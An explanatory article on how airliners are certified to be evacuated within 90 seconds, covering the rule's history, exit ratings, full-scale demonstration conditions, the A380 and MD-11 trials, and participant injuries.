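# Aircraft evacuation certification: full-scale demonstrations and certification by analysis

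## The 90-second rule and where it came from

Before a new type of large airliner can enter service, its manufacturer must show the regulator that a full load of passengers and crew can reach the ground within 90 seconds in an emergency. This part of the airliner's safety approval is called evacuation certification. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the requirement in section 25.803 of its airworthiness standards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies a nearly identical rule.

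A manufacturer can comply by holding a full-scale demonstration, in which volunteers fill every seat and leave the aircraft on a signal, in near darkness and through half of the exits. If the regulator agrees, the manufacturer can instead calculate the evacuation time from test data, which is known as certification by analysis.

Section 25.803, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency Provisions* (2013), requires every passenger and crew area to have emergency means of rapid evacuation after a crash landing, with the landing gear up or down. Designers must consider that the aircraft may be on fire. If an aircraft has more than 44 passenger seats, the manufacturer must also show that everyone on board can reach the ground within 90 seconds. This applies with the largest number of seats for which the manufacturer wants approval, plus the crew that the operating rules require.

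A full-scale demonstration is required unless the head of the FAA finds that "a combination of analysis and testing" will give data equivalent to a demonstration's, so analysis alone does not qualify. This wording dates from 1990 and was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency evacuation* in February 2026.

### History

Before 1965 the FAA regulated the parts of an evacuation system, such as the size and number of the exits, and assumed that an aircraft with the right parts could be evacuated in time. On March 3, 1965, it adopted the first rule to test the whole process, which applied to airlines. *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012), an FAA advisory circular on complying with the evacuation rules, describes the 1965 rule. Each airline had to empty a full aircraft in two minutes through no more than half of its exits. The demonstration mainly tested whether the crew could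 carry out the airline's emergency procedures and whether the airline had given them duties they could realistically perform. An airline had to hold a demonstration when it introduced a new type of aircraft, raised the number of seats by five percent or more, or made a major change to the cabin that would affect evacuation.

Airlines had until October 6, 1965 to comply. Five weeks later, on November 11, a United Airlines Boeing 727 touched down short of the runway at Salt Lake City. The main landing gear sheared off and ruptured fuel lines, and the cabin caught fire. Of the 85 passengers, 43 died; all six crew members survived. The Civil Aeronautics Board found that no passenger had suffered an impact injury that would have prevented escape. According to the FAA's *Boeing Model 727-22*, airlines at that time let flight attendants sit in any free seat. At Salt Lake City, passengers pressed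 up against the main cabin door and kept a flight attendant from opening it at once. A passenger opened the galley door but could not deploy its slide without instructions.

In January 1966 the FAA set up a task force on crash survival and evacuation, and in July it proposed new rules. The proposal, FAA's *Crashworthiness and Passenger Evacuation* (1966), conceded that detailed equipment requirements had not ensured fast evacuation. Aircraft that met them all could still take too long, because the time depended on how the parts worked together. The FAA expected evacuation times to vary even more among the larger aircraft then under development. It therefore wanted manufacturers to test each new type as a whole before certification.

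The FAA's final rule, *Crashworthiness and Passenger Evacuation Standards; Transport Category Airplanes* (1967), took effect on October 24, 1967. It set a 90-second limit for manufacturers' evacuation demonstrations and cut the airlines' limit from two minutes to 90 seconds. Some commenters had wanted only airlines to conduct demonstrations, and others had wanted manufacturers to test under the airlines' conditions. The FAA rejected both proposals. It argued that how fast people can leave an aircraft depends heavily on its design, so evacuation should be tested as part of design approval. It also argued that the manufacturer's test evaluated the aircraft, so it did not need the detailed conditions on crew training and procedures that mattered for an airline.

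For the next eleven years, manufacturers and airlines ran separate demonstrations with the same time limit. The manufacturer's tested the doors, aisles and slides, while the airline's tested its crews and their procedures. An airline could use up to half of the exits, but a manufacturer had to use those on one side of the fuselage, which ensured that every required type of exit was tested.

In an amendment that took effect on December 1, 1978, the FAA replaced the manufacturers' test conditions with ones that satisfied both sets of rules, so a single demonstration could serve both purposes. It also expanded the use of analysis, which had previously been allowed only for rearranged cabins and for changes of up to five percent in the number of seats.

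Since 1982 an airline has been able to rely on a demonstration by the manufacturer or another airline and run only a smaller test of its own. In that test, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* (1993), crew members must open half of the exits and have usable slides within 15 seconds. In 2004 the FAA extended the requirement for this smaller test to airlines whose own crews had taken part in the manufacturer's demonstration. The FAA's *Revision of Emergency Evacuation Demonstration Procedures To Improve Participant Safety* (2004) explains that manufacturers could now inflate the slides before the start, so a demonstration done that way might not cover all of an airline crew's duties.

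### Why 90 seconds

Official accounts give two explanations for the 90-second limit. One, which the FAA gave and the Office of Technology Assessment, an adviser to the US Congress on technical questions, later repeated, is that slides had improved. In its 1966 proposal, the FAA wrote that slides that deploy and inflate automatically had in some cases cut evacuation times by 30 seconds or more, so it took 30 seconds off the two-minute limit. The FAA did not require a new demonstration for aircraft that had already met the old limit with older slides, because those aircraft would have to be fitted with the new slides anyway.

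The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, lists the 90-second test among the changes that followed the Salt Lake City accident (*FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection*, 2020).

These explanations are compatible. The crash helps to explain why the FAA acted when it did, and the slides explain why it chose 90 seconds instead of keeping 120. Fires after accidents at Denver in 1961 and Rome in 1964 had already shown that the evacuation rules were inadequate, and the FAA was considering changes when the 727 crashed. The FAA said the accident "prompted quicker action".

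The FAA based the 90-second limit on what good equipment could achieve in the mid-1960s, not on a measurement of how long people can survive in a burning cabin. Some commenters told the FAA that 90 seconds was too long, some that it was too short, and some that there should be no limit. The FAA replied that numerous demonstrations had shown the figure to be reasonable for the time being, and that it would consider changes as better equipment reduced evacuation times, but it has never lowered the limit. The figure is easier to defend as a standard for comparing aircraft than as an estimate of the time people would have in a fire.

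### Exit types and seat limits

A fast evacuation alone does not entitle a manufacturer to more seats. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes the FAA's position that the demonstration "is not an acceptable evacuation performance standard". The FAA meant that a manufacturer must also meet specific requirements for equipment and cabin layout. For example, exits on the same side of a deck may be no more than 60 feet apart, and each must open fully within 10 seconds.

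The most important of these other requirements is the exit rating, the number of passenger seats allowed for each pair of corresponding exits on opposite sides of the cabin. FAA's *Type and Number of Passenger Emergency Exits Required in Transport Category Airplanes* (1996) explains that regulators count exits in pairs because the standards assume fire or damage will make half of the exits unusable. The table gives the ratings in EASA's *CS 25.801 Ditching*, a part of the European standards that covers emergency provisions generally.

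| Exit type | Minimum opening, width by height (inches) | Passenger seats allowed per pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 × 72 | 110 |
| B | 32 × 72 | 75 |
| C | 30 × 48 | 55 |
| I | 24 × 48 | 45 |
| II | 20 × 44 | 40 |
| III | 20 × 36 | 35 |
| IV | 19 × 26 | 9 |

Type III and IV exits are the small hatches typically found over the wing. Type A is a door wide enough for two people to leave side by side. The FAA created Type A in 1967, when manufacturers were designing much larger aircraft. It at first allowed 100 seats per pair of these doors, set at 85 percent of the capacity shown in tests. The rating later rose to 110. The 1996 rule added Types B and C.

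The seat limit is not always the sum of the exit ratings. Two pairs of Type III exits with fewer than three seat rows between them allow 65 seats, not 70. The FAA had reviewed earlier demonstrations and found that people never got out through two such exits at twice the rate of one, because too few of them walked past the first exit to use the second.

The exits and the demonstrated evacuation each limit the number of seats, and the lower limit applies. An aircraft with four pairs of Type A exits can have at most 440 passenger seats, even if everyone gets out in 70 seconds. The FAA also warned that having enough exits for a given number of seats does not guarantee approval, since the demonstrated evacuation may support fewer. In the FAA circular's example, 440 passengers take part and only 420 are out after 90 seconds. The demonstration has failed, but the FAA may still approve a cabin of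 up to 420 seats, depending mainly on the reason for the failure.

The Boeing 777 shows how the two limits combine. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, its approved capacity rose from 440 passengers to 550 after Boeing added a pair of exits and submitted an analysis based on an earlier demonstration. The increase of 110 equals the rating of one pair of Type A exits.

Airlines often install fewer seats than the approved maximum. In 2017, the average Boeing 737-800 in the United States had 166 seats, while the approved maximum was 189. An airline can add seats up to that maximum without a new FAA certification, so the manufacturer has to show that a full cabin with the maximum number of seats can be evacuated within 90 seconds.

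### The European rule

EASA's version of section 25.803, CS 25.803, has the same 44-seat threshold, 90-second limit and two routes to compliance. The wording is almost identical, except that "the Agency" rather than "the Administrator" decides whether analysis and testing will do. EASA also accepts the relevant parts of the FAA's 2012 circular as a way of complying with its rule. The American standards also apply to foreign aircraft that enter the United States under an airworthiness agreement. A manufacturer that sells in both markets can therefore plan its evidence around much the same requirements, although each agency decides for itself whether an aircraft complies.

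### The parties

Manufacturers carry out the demonstrations and analyses. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that they have a commercial interest in the largest number of seats the rules permit, because that is what airlines want to buy. The FAA and EASA write the rules, approve the plans and judge the results. Airlines train the crews and decide how many of the permitted seats to install.

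Cabin crew and pilot unions have often opposed changes they thought would weaken the rules. In 1984 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove two overwing exits from its 747. Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, told Runway Girl Network, an aviation news site, that both groups had raised concerns about the request. The unions later campaigned for the rule that keeps exits within 60 feet of each other.

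Most of these parties met in a working group that the FAA's advisory committee on rulemaking set up in 1991. The group included manufacturers, airlines, regulators, unions and passenger associations from the United States and Europe. They could not agree on how far analysis should replace demonstrations. The Association of Flight Attendants feared losing information about how crews perform. The Air Line Pilots Association thought the group's report leaned towards approval by analysis alone.

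Passenger groups have focused on the cabin. In 2015 one petitioned the FAA to set minimum seat dimensions, arguing that passengers had grown larger while seat pitch, the spacing of the rows measured from one seat back to the next, had shrunk. In 2018 Congress ordered the FAA to review evacuation certification with the interested parties. The FAA convened a committee, which met from October 2019 to May 2020, and the agency sent its report to Congress in March 2022 (FAA, 2022).

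## Staging and timing a full-scale demonstration

A manufacturer preparing a full-scale demonstration must meet the test conditions listed in the nineteen paragraphs of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix J to Part 25*. The FAA explains how to meet them in a 2012 advisory circular, 25.803-1A. The circular is not binding, and the FAA will consider other methods.

Most of the conditions exist to make demonstrations comparable. The FAA uses the 90-second limit as a benchmark, and the Office of Technology Assessment argued in *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification* that a benchmark is useful only if test conditions and results are comparable. It added that manufacturers are reluctant to run more than the minimum number of tests, so a mistake usually can't be averaged out over several trials. The FAA estimated in 2004 that a demonstration cost between $1 million and $2 million, so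 an error that invalidates the result is expensive, and repeating the test puts a second group of volunteers at risk of injury.

### The plan and the cabin

The manufacturer first writes a plan that gives the time and place of the demonstration, the layout of the aircraft and the training the crew will receive. The FAA asks for the plan as early as possible so that the agency can request changes, approve it and arrange for staff to attend.

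The cabin should be as cramped as the rules and the manufacturer's plans allow, but it need not match any layout that an airline will fly. The manufacturer sets the aisles, cross aisles and passageways to the narrowest widths it expects to certify, which can mean combining the tightest features of several layouts. If it later offers airlines a narrower passage, it may have to produce new evidence. Galleys can be mock-ups, and the seats need no approval for flight. A row built for five may hold six passengers if all six fit and each has a seat belt. The FAA approves the layout beforehand and inspects the aircraft to confirm that it matches.

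The demonstration uses the smallest crew that the operating rules allow for the number of passengers. A cabin with slightly fewer passengers can be harder to empty if it also has fewer flight attendants. In an example from the FAA, an aircraft with 201 passengers needs five attendants and one with 199 needs only four, a reduction of one percent in passengers and a fifth in cabin crew. If it is not obvious which arrangement is harder, the manufacturer can propose a demonstration with one attendant fewer than the rules require. If the demonstration uses more attendants than the minimum, airlines must carry the same number of extra attendants on that aircraft, however many seats they install.

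The aircraft stands in its normal position on its landing gear, with all its emergency equipment installed. The FAA decided in 1967 not to make manufacturers simulate a crash. It did assume that the crash would happen during takeoff, so internal doors and curtains must be in their takeoff positions. One commenter suggested different time limits for aircraft that come to rest at different angles. The FAA rejected this because it saw no connection between an aircraft's angle and how urgently people need to leave it.

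The slides must be the type that the aircraft will use in service, and their own approval tests should be far enough along to show that they are reliable. The FAA does not treat the demonstration as a way of finding faulty equipment. If the manufacturer changes a slide afterwards, it should assess whether the change could have affected the result.

### Choosing and training the crew

Every crew member must know how the exits and emergency equipment work. If the demonstration is also to satisfy the rule for airlines, the flight attendants must come from a regularly scheduled line crew, which normally works on passenger flights. A manufacturer that needs only its own approval can use other people, but an airline may then have to hold a second full-scale demonstration before putting the aircraft into service.

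The attendants' training should resemble, in content and length, the evacuation training an airline gives when it adds a new aircraft type to its fleet. They may not train for the conditions of the demonstration, except on safety matters such as recognizing the signal to stop. The FAA advises against using instructors, supervisors, union safety representatives or anyone else likely to know more about evacuation demonstrations than an average attendant. The manufacturer brings more attendants than it needs, and the FAA picks who takes part.

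These precautions are meant to stop a manufacturer from getting a good time by using a crew far better prepared than the ones who will fly the aircraft. For the same reason, all airlines that rely on the demonstration base their training programs on the training the successful crew received.

The FAA's *Miscellaneous Changes to Emergency Evacuation Demonstration Procedures, Exit Handle Illumination Requirements* (1993) stopped pilots from helping in the cabin during demonstrations, because in a real emergency they might be injured, busy shutting down the engines, or unaware that a flight attendant had started an evacuation. The National Transportation Safety Board told the FAA that it had found numerous evacuations in which the pilots were not available. One commenter proposed letting pilots help after a fixed delay, but the FAA replied that a delay would not account for evacuations in which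 no pilot came at all. Pilots now stay in the cockpit for as long as their emergency procedures would take, then leave the aircraft, and must still reach the ground within the 90 seconds.

### Recruiting the passengers

Appendix J requires "a representative passenger load of persons in normal health". The FAA interprets normal health as having no medical conditions or physical limitations that could affect the result or make an injury more likely. At least 40 percent of the passengers must be female, at least 35 percent must be over 50, and at least 15 percent must be women over 50. Passengers also carry three dolls, each the size and weight of a two-year-old, to represent infants. The dolls do not count toward the passenger total.

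Fixing the mix prevents a manufacturer from filling the cabin with young men to get a faster time than a competitor. The earlier mix included people over 60 and children under 12. The FAA replaced it in 1993 because older people were at high risk of broken bones and many states' child labor laws prohibited the use of minors. The agency based the new percentages on surveys of airline passengers and on tests of how fast people of different ages and sexes get through an exit. CAMI, the FAA's medical institute, ran some of those tests. A manufacturer can use another mix if it can show that the group would be no faster than the standard one.

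The passengers should also be inexperienced. None may have taken part in a similar demonstration in the previous six months. Appendix J excludes crew members, mechanics and trainers who work with the aircraft, and the FAA advises manufacturers to exclude people who design escape systems or develop evacuation training. The manufacturer's other employees may take part but may not sit next to an exit. Passengers should otherwise sit at random, for example by choosing their own seats, and FAA observers can move them.

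The manufacturer may not rehearse the demonstration or describe it to the participants. Before boarding, it may tell passengers to follow the crew's directions and explain the safety arrangements, such as the signal to stop or the way out of the building. On board, the attendants may give the normal pre-takeoff briefing. The FAA warned in 2004 that the safety briefing must not contain anything that would help people leave the aircraft faster.

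This secrecy complicates informed consent. The FAA advises manufacturers to tell volunteers the purpose of the demonstration, how long it will take, what injuries a slide can cause, and what pay and medical treatment they can expect, but to withhold the time limit and the share of exits that will work. Volunteers can withdraw without penalty until the demonstration begins. After that, people behind them may push anyone who stops at an exit out of the aircraft. Volunteers should learn of this risk before they consent in writing. The FAA also recommends long sleeves, full-length pants, low-heeled shoes, and gloves to protect their hands from the slides.

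### Bags, darkness and concealed exits

After the safety briefing, staff scatter bags, pillows and blankets in the aisles and in front of the exits. Appendix J requires about half of the average amount of carry-on baggage, enough "to create minor obstructions". In practice this is roughly one small bag, filled with clothes or newspaper, per seat row in each aisle, and one pillow or blanket for every two rows. Waiting until after the briefing keeps the scene closer to a normal flight.

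The practice of cluttering the aisles dates from the first demonstrations by airlines. In *Regulations, Procedures, and Equipment for Passenger Emergency Evacuation* (1965), the FAA explained that it chose such conditions to make the tests as realistic as possible without endangering the participants. It therefore rejected a proposal to fill the cabin with smoke, which it thought would excite the passengers and create a hazard.

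The demonstration takes place in near darkness. Light outside the aircraft may not exceed 0.3 foot-candles (about 3 lux), roughly as bright as a cabin lit only by its emergency lights. Once the demonstration begins, only the aircraft's emergency lighting may add to this light. The rule required "dark of night" conditions until 2004, when the FAA relaxed it so that the test director could spot accidents sooner.

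Opponents of that change feared that more light would speed up the evacuation. The FAA replied that it had compared certification tests in daylight and in darkness, with other conditions the same, and found no statistical difference in evacuation rate. It kept the light low to preserve the feel of a night evacuation and to protect participants. On that evidence, a slightly overlit hangar would break the rule but would not make the evacuation much faster.

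Knowing in advance which exits would work could make a much larger difference, because people could head straight for them. The crew's task includes finding out which doors are usable and sending people to them, and the result should include the time this takes. Therefore, neither passengers nor crew may receive any indication of which exits the manufacturer will use.

If equipment outside could reveal which exits will work, people board through a tunnel and staff cover the windows. Cabin cameras may be needed at every exit, because putting them only at the working exits would identify those exits. Slides should also be in place at both working and blocked exits. The FAA prefers a mechanical block that nobody can notice before trying the door. The block must withstand a hard pull, since accidentally opening a blocked exit would probably invalidate the demonstration. If staff have to block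 a door after boarding, an FAA observer can move the flight attendants to another part of the cabin so they do not hear the work.

The demonstration uses one exit from each pair. The manufacturer proposes which ones, subject to the FAA's approval, and at least one must be at floor level. Unpaired exits, such as those in the tail cone, are not used. The FAA excluded tail exits in 1967 because airlines had too little experience using them in emergencies. When the agency revised Appendix J in 2004, one commenter wanted manufacturers to use the combination of exits likely to give the slowest time. The FAA declined because this would have made the standard stricter.

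Since 2004, manufacturers have also been allowed to inflate the slides before the demonstration starts, so that nobody can jump before a slide is ready. They must then account separately for the exit preparation time, which runs from the start signal until the first person through an exit reaches the ground. The FAA said they should allow for the time an attendant needs to open the door and judge whether the exit is usable, the time the slide needs to inflate, and the queue that forms meanwhile, which can affect the first part of the flow. Manufacturers can reproduce many of these delays by opening the exits at the right moment during the demonstration. A manufacturer that cannot find a satisfactory method must leave the slides packed.

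### From the start signal to the last person on the ground

Passengers and crew start in their seats with belts fastened. Attendants sit normally, without a hand on the buckle. Staff then cut the ground power, which turns off the normal cabin lights. This should be the first sign to anyone on board that the demonstration has begun. An earlier sound or movement would let people prepare, and the measured time would then leave out their reaction time.

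FAA observers stand inside the cabin where they expect difficulties, and outside at each exit in use. If there is no room for them on board, the manufacturer should film the interior instead. The FAA strongly recommends filming inside and outside in any case, because the recordings provide data, help explain anything unusual, and may be the best evidence of what went wrong after a failure.

Safety staff outside the aircraft may step in to prevent an injury, but they may not otherwise help people out or reposition a slide. At overwing exits with removable hatches, they may take a hatch only when it is at least halfway out, and they may not encourage the person inside to pass it to them. If their help made the evacuation significantly faster, the FAA can invalidate the demonstration, or accept it and add a time penalty to the exit concerned, which could put that exit over the 90-second limit.

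The test director should be able to stop the demonstration if it becomes dangerous, preferably with a signal everyone on board has learned beforehand.

The evacuation ends when the last passenger or crew member is clear of the slide and has both feet on the ground. At an overwing exit without its own slide, the manufacturer can place a ramp against the wing, and people count as having reached the ground once they are on the ramp. The ramp may not take people faster than the aircraft's own way down from the wing would in a crash, because a faster ramp could shorten the evacuation with equipment the aircraft doesn't carry. The FAA considers this condition met if the ramp is no wider than the required escape route.

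The clock runs until the last person is on the ground, so an aircraft can fail because of one crowded door even if every other door has been clear for 20 seconds. Much of the attendants' work is therefore sending people from long queues to shorter ones.

### Failure and partial credit

If anyone is still on board or on a slide after 90 seconds, the demonstration fails. The manufacturer should not repeat it until it has found and corrected the causes and told the FAA what it has done. The repeat requires different passengers and crew, because the first group knows the aircraft and the procedure. Attendants who were in the original pool but did not take part remain eligible. If the manufacturer changes the attendants' procedures to pass the second time, it must document the changes and add them to the training program.

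The manufacturer can also ask for approval of a lower passenger capacity. In the FAA's example, 420 of 440 passengers get out in time. The FAA considers why the demonstration failed and how many of the crew got out in time. The case for approval is weaker if several attendants were still on board than if the whole crew was on the ground. The manufacturer has to submit its test records, including film from inside and outside the aircraft, before the FAA decides.

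Partial credit is fairly new in the FAA's written guidance. Under the 1989 circular, which the current one replaced, the FAA gave no credit for people who had reached the ground unless everyone had.

### The Airbus A380 demonstration

On March 26, 2006, Airbus tested the evacuation of the A380, an airliner with two full passenger decks, in a hangar at its Hamburg plant. Daly, the only journalist among the volunteers, writes in *Airbus A380 evacuation trial full report* that EASA and the FAA had decided the aircraft's size and layout made a live demonstration unavoidable. They also asked Airbus to evacuate both decks at once, to see whether the slides would interfere with each other.

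The aircraft carried 853 passengers, 538 on the main deck and 315 on the upper deck, with 18 cabin crew and two pilots. Its eight pairs of Type A exits are rated for a total of 880 seats, so the demonstration, not the exits, would set the limit. Airbus based the number of cabin crew on one attendant for each of the 16 doors plus a supervisor for each deck, according to Kingsley-Jones in *Test set for 'late summer' to certificate the airliner*.

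The attendants came from a pool of 42 Lufthansa crew members. They had 14 hours of training over three days, plus half a day on the aircraft. *Full-Scale Insights (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes how Airbus taught them to shout short commands, reinforce them with gestures and send people past crowded doors to quieter ones. They also learned to sometimes hold passengers back at the overwing exit so that the large platform outside did not fill up. This went against the habits of crews trained to stop passengers only when something is wrong.

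More than 1,000 volunteers came to Hamburg, half of them Airbus employees and half members of local gyms. Under the age and sex rules, the 853 on board had to include at least 342 women, 299 people over 50 and 128 women over 50. Airbus also gave the volunteers an agility test. Daly called it superficial and thought it would exclude only the very elderly or infirm. The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aerospace, wrote that no manufacturer had made such an assessment before an evacuation demonstration. The society accepted that screening might reasonably protect participants but objected that the screening did not reflect normal airline operations. Recruiting at gyms may have mattered more than the test, because it probably produced a fitter group before any screening.

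Airbus inflated the A380's upper-deck slides before the trial. EASA had determined that this gave no advantage because the doors took about as long to open as the slides took to inflate. A black curtain hid most of the aircraft from the volunteers, cardboard boxes blocked the view underneath it, and the window blinds were down. Although Appendix J lets the manufacturer propose the exits, the regulators chose them for this trial, according to the journal notice *A380 successful evacuation trial* (2006). The plan was to tell Airbus which exits they had chosen 48 hours ahead and not to tell the crew. EASA blocked all the doors on the left.

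Before the test, FlightGlobal's *Airbus confident of safely evacuating over 750 people during full-scale test* reported that 16 observers from the FAA and EASA would watch, aided by 40 infrared cameras. Daly, who took part, remembered a moment of silence when the lights went out, then attendants shouting in German, which he did not understand. He thought he would have reacted a second or two faster to English and to the signs of a real emergency. He went to the door he had chosen in advance, heard an attendant shout that it did not work, and climbed along an empty row of seats to the opposite door.

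Everyone was out in 78 seconds, as EASA's *Agency certifies world's largest airliner A380* confirms. *Over in a Flash* (Rosenkrans, 2007) gives unofficial figures for each door, taken from two videos shot outside the aircraft. In the table, M is the main deck, U is the upper deck, and the doors are numbered from front to back. Times are in seconds after the lights went out.

| Exit | People evacuated | First person on slide | Last person on ground |
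|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 108 | 13 | 72 |
| M2 | 101 | 13 | 71 |
| M3 (overwing) | 109 | 11 | 78 |
| M4 | 139 | 12 | 77 |
| M5 | 94 | 13 | 75 |
| U1 | 102 | 12 | 74 |
| U2 | 98 | 10 | 75 |
| U3 | 122 | 12 | 78 |

All eight exits finished within seven seconds of each other, so no door stood idle for long while people queued at another. The number of people using each exit varied much more. Forty-five more people left through M4 than through M5, the door behind it, although the crew had trained to redirect passengers from one to the other. M4 finished only two seconds later because people left through it faster. Once the first person was on the slide, about 2.1 people per second went through M4 and about 1.5 through M5.

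The videos show a few disturbances. One passenger at M5 stepped out, grabbed the door frame and turned back before jumping, and others went around them for about four seconds. An attendant at U1 spent about ten seconds checking for remaining passengers before leaving. Crowding on the overwing slide bent its inflated side barrier outward for about 17 seconds, and about half a dozen people lost their balance or fell onto the slide. Airbus reinforced the barrier afterwards.

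Daly also recalled dozens of people in the dark outside, playing rescue workers and screaming at passengers to jump and run. Airbus had 80 assistants at the slides to handle people as they reached the ground. Under the FAA's circular of the time, safety staff were not to aid participants until they had cleared the slide, so shouting at people still in the doorway comes close to the limit of what the guidance allowed. It is hard to judge how much the shouting affected the evacuation time, since the flight attendants were shouting too.

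The regulators had reserved the right to reject an evacuation completed in under 90 seconds if something in it worried them. Francis Guimera, the A380's safety director, told FlightGlobal before the test that they might object if the crew cleared a blockage by luck. Airbus expected to get more than 750 people out in time and planned to repeat the test if the number fell below 650. It evidently expected approval for fewer than 853 seats if some people were late. This was six years before the FAA added partial credit to its circular.

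Within days, EASA and the FAA accepted the result and set the maximum at 853 passengers. Airbus would need another demonstration to raise that limit. Three days after the main test, Airbus ran a smaller one to study crowding between the decks. In that test, 220 people from both decks left through a single main-deck door within two minutes.

Reports of the injuries differ slightly. The Los Angeles Times' *32 Hurt in Airbus Test Evacuation* reported 32 injured, including one person with a broken leg, and quoted an Airbus spokesman who said the number was in line with expectations. Rosenkrans later reported 33, all passengers, or just under 4 percent of those on board. Most had friction burns, bruises or sprained knees. Airbus classed the injuries as minor, although one passenger had a fractured femur.

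## Injuries to participants and the changes they led to

Some participants in full-scale demonstrations are injured. The most often quoted figures come from *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification*, which covers 1972 to 1991 in two groups. In 1995 the FAA published a lower count for the same years.

| Period | Demonstrations | Participants | Injured | Share injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1980 | 7 | 2,571 | 166 | 6.5% |
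| 1981–1991 | 12 | 3,761 | 212 | 5.6% |
| 1972–1991 (FAA count) | 19 | 5,797 | 269 | 4.6% |

The FAA counted as many demonstrations as the other two rows combined, but 535 fewer participants and 109 fewer injuries. The agency did not explain the difference, so it is hard to say whether demonstrations became safer. The fall from 6.5 to 5.6 percent is small enough to be due to chance. If the FAA's 19 demonstrations include the same seven from before 1981, the rate in the other twelve was only about 3 percent. On any of these figures, about one participant in 20 was injured over the whole period.

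None of the published counts has a definition of injury, and they include everything from scrapes to permanent paralysis. The FAA knew the types of injury in seven of its 19 demonstrations. Of the 216 people injured in those seven, 108 had cuts or abrasions, 63 had sprains or strains, 32 had bruises and 13 had fractures. These seven demonstrations account for four-fifths of the injuries in the FAA's count, so either they were unusually rough or staff at the others kept poorer records. The FAA had no detailed descriptions of most injuries and could not grade them all, but thought most were probably not serious. At these rates, a demonstration with about 420 people on board would injure 20 to 25 of them, including one or two with fractures.

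The records contain even less information about the stage of the evacuation at which people were hurt. The FAA blamed the descent for the injuries, because hundreds of people jump from a doorway in the dark and slide as far as 25 feet. At least twice, someone left the aircraft before the slide was ready, but neither person was seriously injured.

### The MD-11 demonstrations of October 1991

McDonnell Douglas wanted approval to carry 410 passengers on its MD-11, a wide-body airliner that normally had 287 seats. On October 26, 1991, it held two demonstrations in a darkened hangar in Long Beach, California, each with 410 passengers and 11 crew members. Stars and Stripes' *Jetliner evacuation tests injure 47* (1991), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the demonstrations.

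The first demonstration injured at least 11 people, some of whom broke bones. The company went ahead with the second, in which Dorothy Myles, a 60-year-old from Long Beach, apparently went down a slide headfirst and hit the hangar floor. The impact broke her spine and paralyzed her from the neck down, and her doctors expected the paralysis to be permanent. Neither demonstration met the 90-second limit, and together they injured at least 46 people besides Myles. Six of the 46 had fractures, and two of those six were hospitalized.

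Conditions that day were harsher than usual, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The rules then called for the "dark of night", which the FAA interpreted to mean that the area outside the aircraft should be pitch-black. Staff shielded the passengers even from the light of the video monitors. The flight attendants came from different countries and coordinated poorly. The darkness and confusion could plausibly have made the evacuation slower and more dangerous, but there were only two attempts, both under these conditions, so nobody could separate their effects from those of the crowded cabin.

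If different people took part in each demonstration, the 47 injuries among 842 participants come to 5.6 percent, the same as the average for 1981 to 1991. But the injuries were unusually severe. Seven people broke bones, more than twice the number expected from the FAA's figures for two demonstrations of this size.

Most of the participants were McDonnell Douglas employees. Myles was one of 54 people the company had recruited from local senior citizens' centers and paid $49 for the day. A spokeswoman said the company had recruited them to meet a requirement that 15 percent of the passengers be 51 or older. The age rule was meant to keep demonstrations comparable, but here it also led the company to recruit people who were more likely than average to be injured.

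McDonnell Douglas staff later said that California's workplace safety agency would not let the company repeat the demonstration with slides in total darkness. In the company's successful retest in December 1992, people stepped onto level platforms or gentle ramps instead of using slides.

### The working group's report

After the MD-11 demonstrations, the FAA gave its working group on evacuation standards the second task of recommending ways to eliminate or minimize injuries to participants.

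In its January 1993 report, the group accepted that demonstrations, as the rules then defined them, could injure people. It called them useful for comparing a new and unusual aircraft with the existing standard. But it said manufacturers should expose people to the test conditions only after considering every other way of getting the data, and should hold a full demonstration only when they lacked approved test data to support an analysis. The group also recommended research on safer slides, on testing slides separately from the flow of people through the cabin, and on which age and sex groups were least likely to be injured. It wanted the FAA to start collecting injury data systematically.

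Meanwhile, some people wanted a stricter standard. *FAA Evacuation Standards* (1993), a summary for Congress by its auditors, the GAO, examined a proposal to cut the limit to 60 seconds. It found that aircraft would need more or larger exits and would have to carry fewer passengers.

Three organizations in the working group wrote letters of dissent. According to the FAA's summary, they objected that the group had never systematically reviewed what caused the injuries, so it could not make meaningful recommendations for preventing them. They thought the group had instead concentrated on an approach that would effectively abolish the full-scale demonstration. The Air Line Pilots Association said the report leaned towards analysis because there were no injury rates for anything between a full demonstration and analysis alone.

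The complaint about causes was well founded, because the FAA knew little about most of the injuries. It weakens the case for particular changes, such as a different light level, more than the case for holding fewer demonstrations, since fewer people on slides will mean fewer slide injuries whatever the cause of each one.

The wider committee approved the report by 11 votes to 1. Its papers, collected with the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Emergency Evacuation Subcommittee; Performance Standards Working Group* (1991), record further disagreement. In November 1993 the members dealing with evacuation unanimously approved draft changes to the test conditions, then split 7 to 7 over a draft circular on when and how a manufacturer could use analysis. A revised draft did not win agreement either, but James Likes, a Boeing employee and the committee's assistant chairman for evacuation,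 sent it to the FAA in February 1996. The FAA said it would continue on its own and issued the new circular in 2012. The 1993 votes suggest that the parties were willing to make demonstrations safer but could not agree on when analysis could replace them.

The draft circular also included the advice, now in the 2012 version, to find and correct the causes of a failure before trying again. Following it would probably have prevented the second Long Beach demonstration, which took place on the same day as the first. However, the draft still allowed crew members from more than one airline to work together in a demonstration.

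### The 1993 change to the age and sex mix

The mix that the FAA adopted in September 1993 dropped children and the requirement to include people over 60. Manufacturers could already leave out both groups under guidance from 1989, which let them replace children with adults and people over 60 with a larger number of people aged 51 to 60. One of the two mixes in that guidance required at least 20 percent of the passengers to be over 50, and the other required 25 percent. For a 410-passenger aircraft, that meant 82 or 103 people. The 1993 rule requires 35 percent, or 144 people. It sets no upper age limit, so a 60-year-old volunteer like Myles could still take part.

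The FAA did not intend the new mix to be easier. The evacuation speed tests on which the new percentages were based support the claim that the old and new groups have similar average speeds. But a demonstration lasts until the last person is on the ground, so a few very slow passengers can affect the total time more than the average speed does. The old mix was more likely to include such passengers because it required a share of people over 60.

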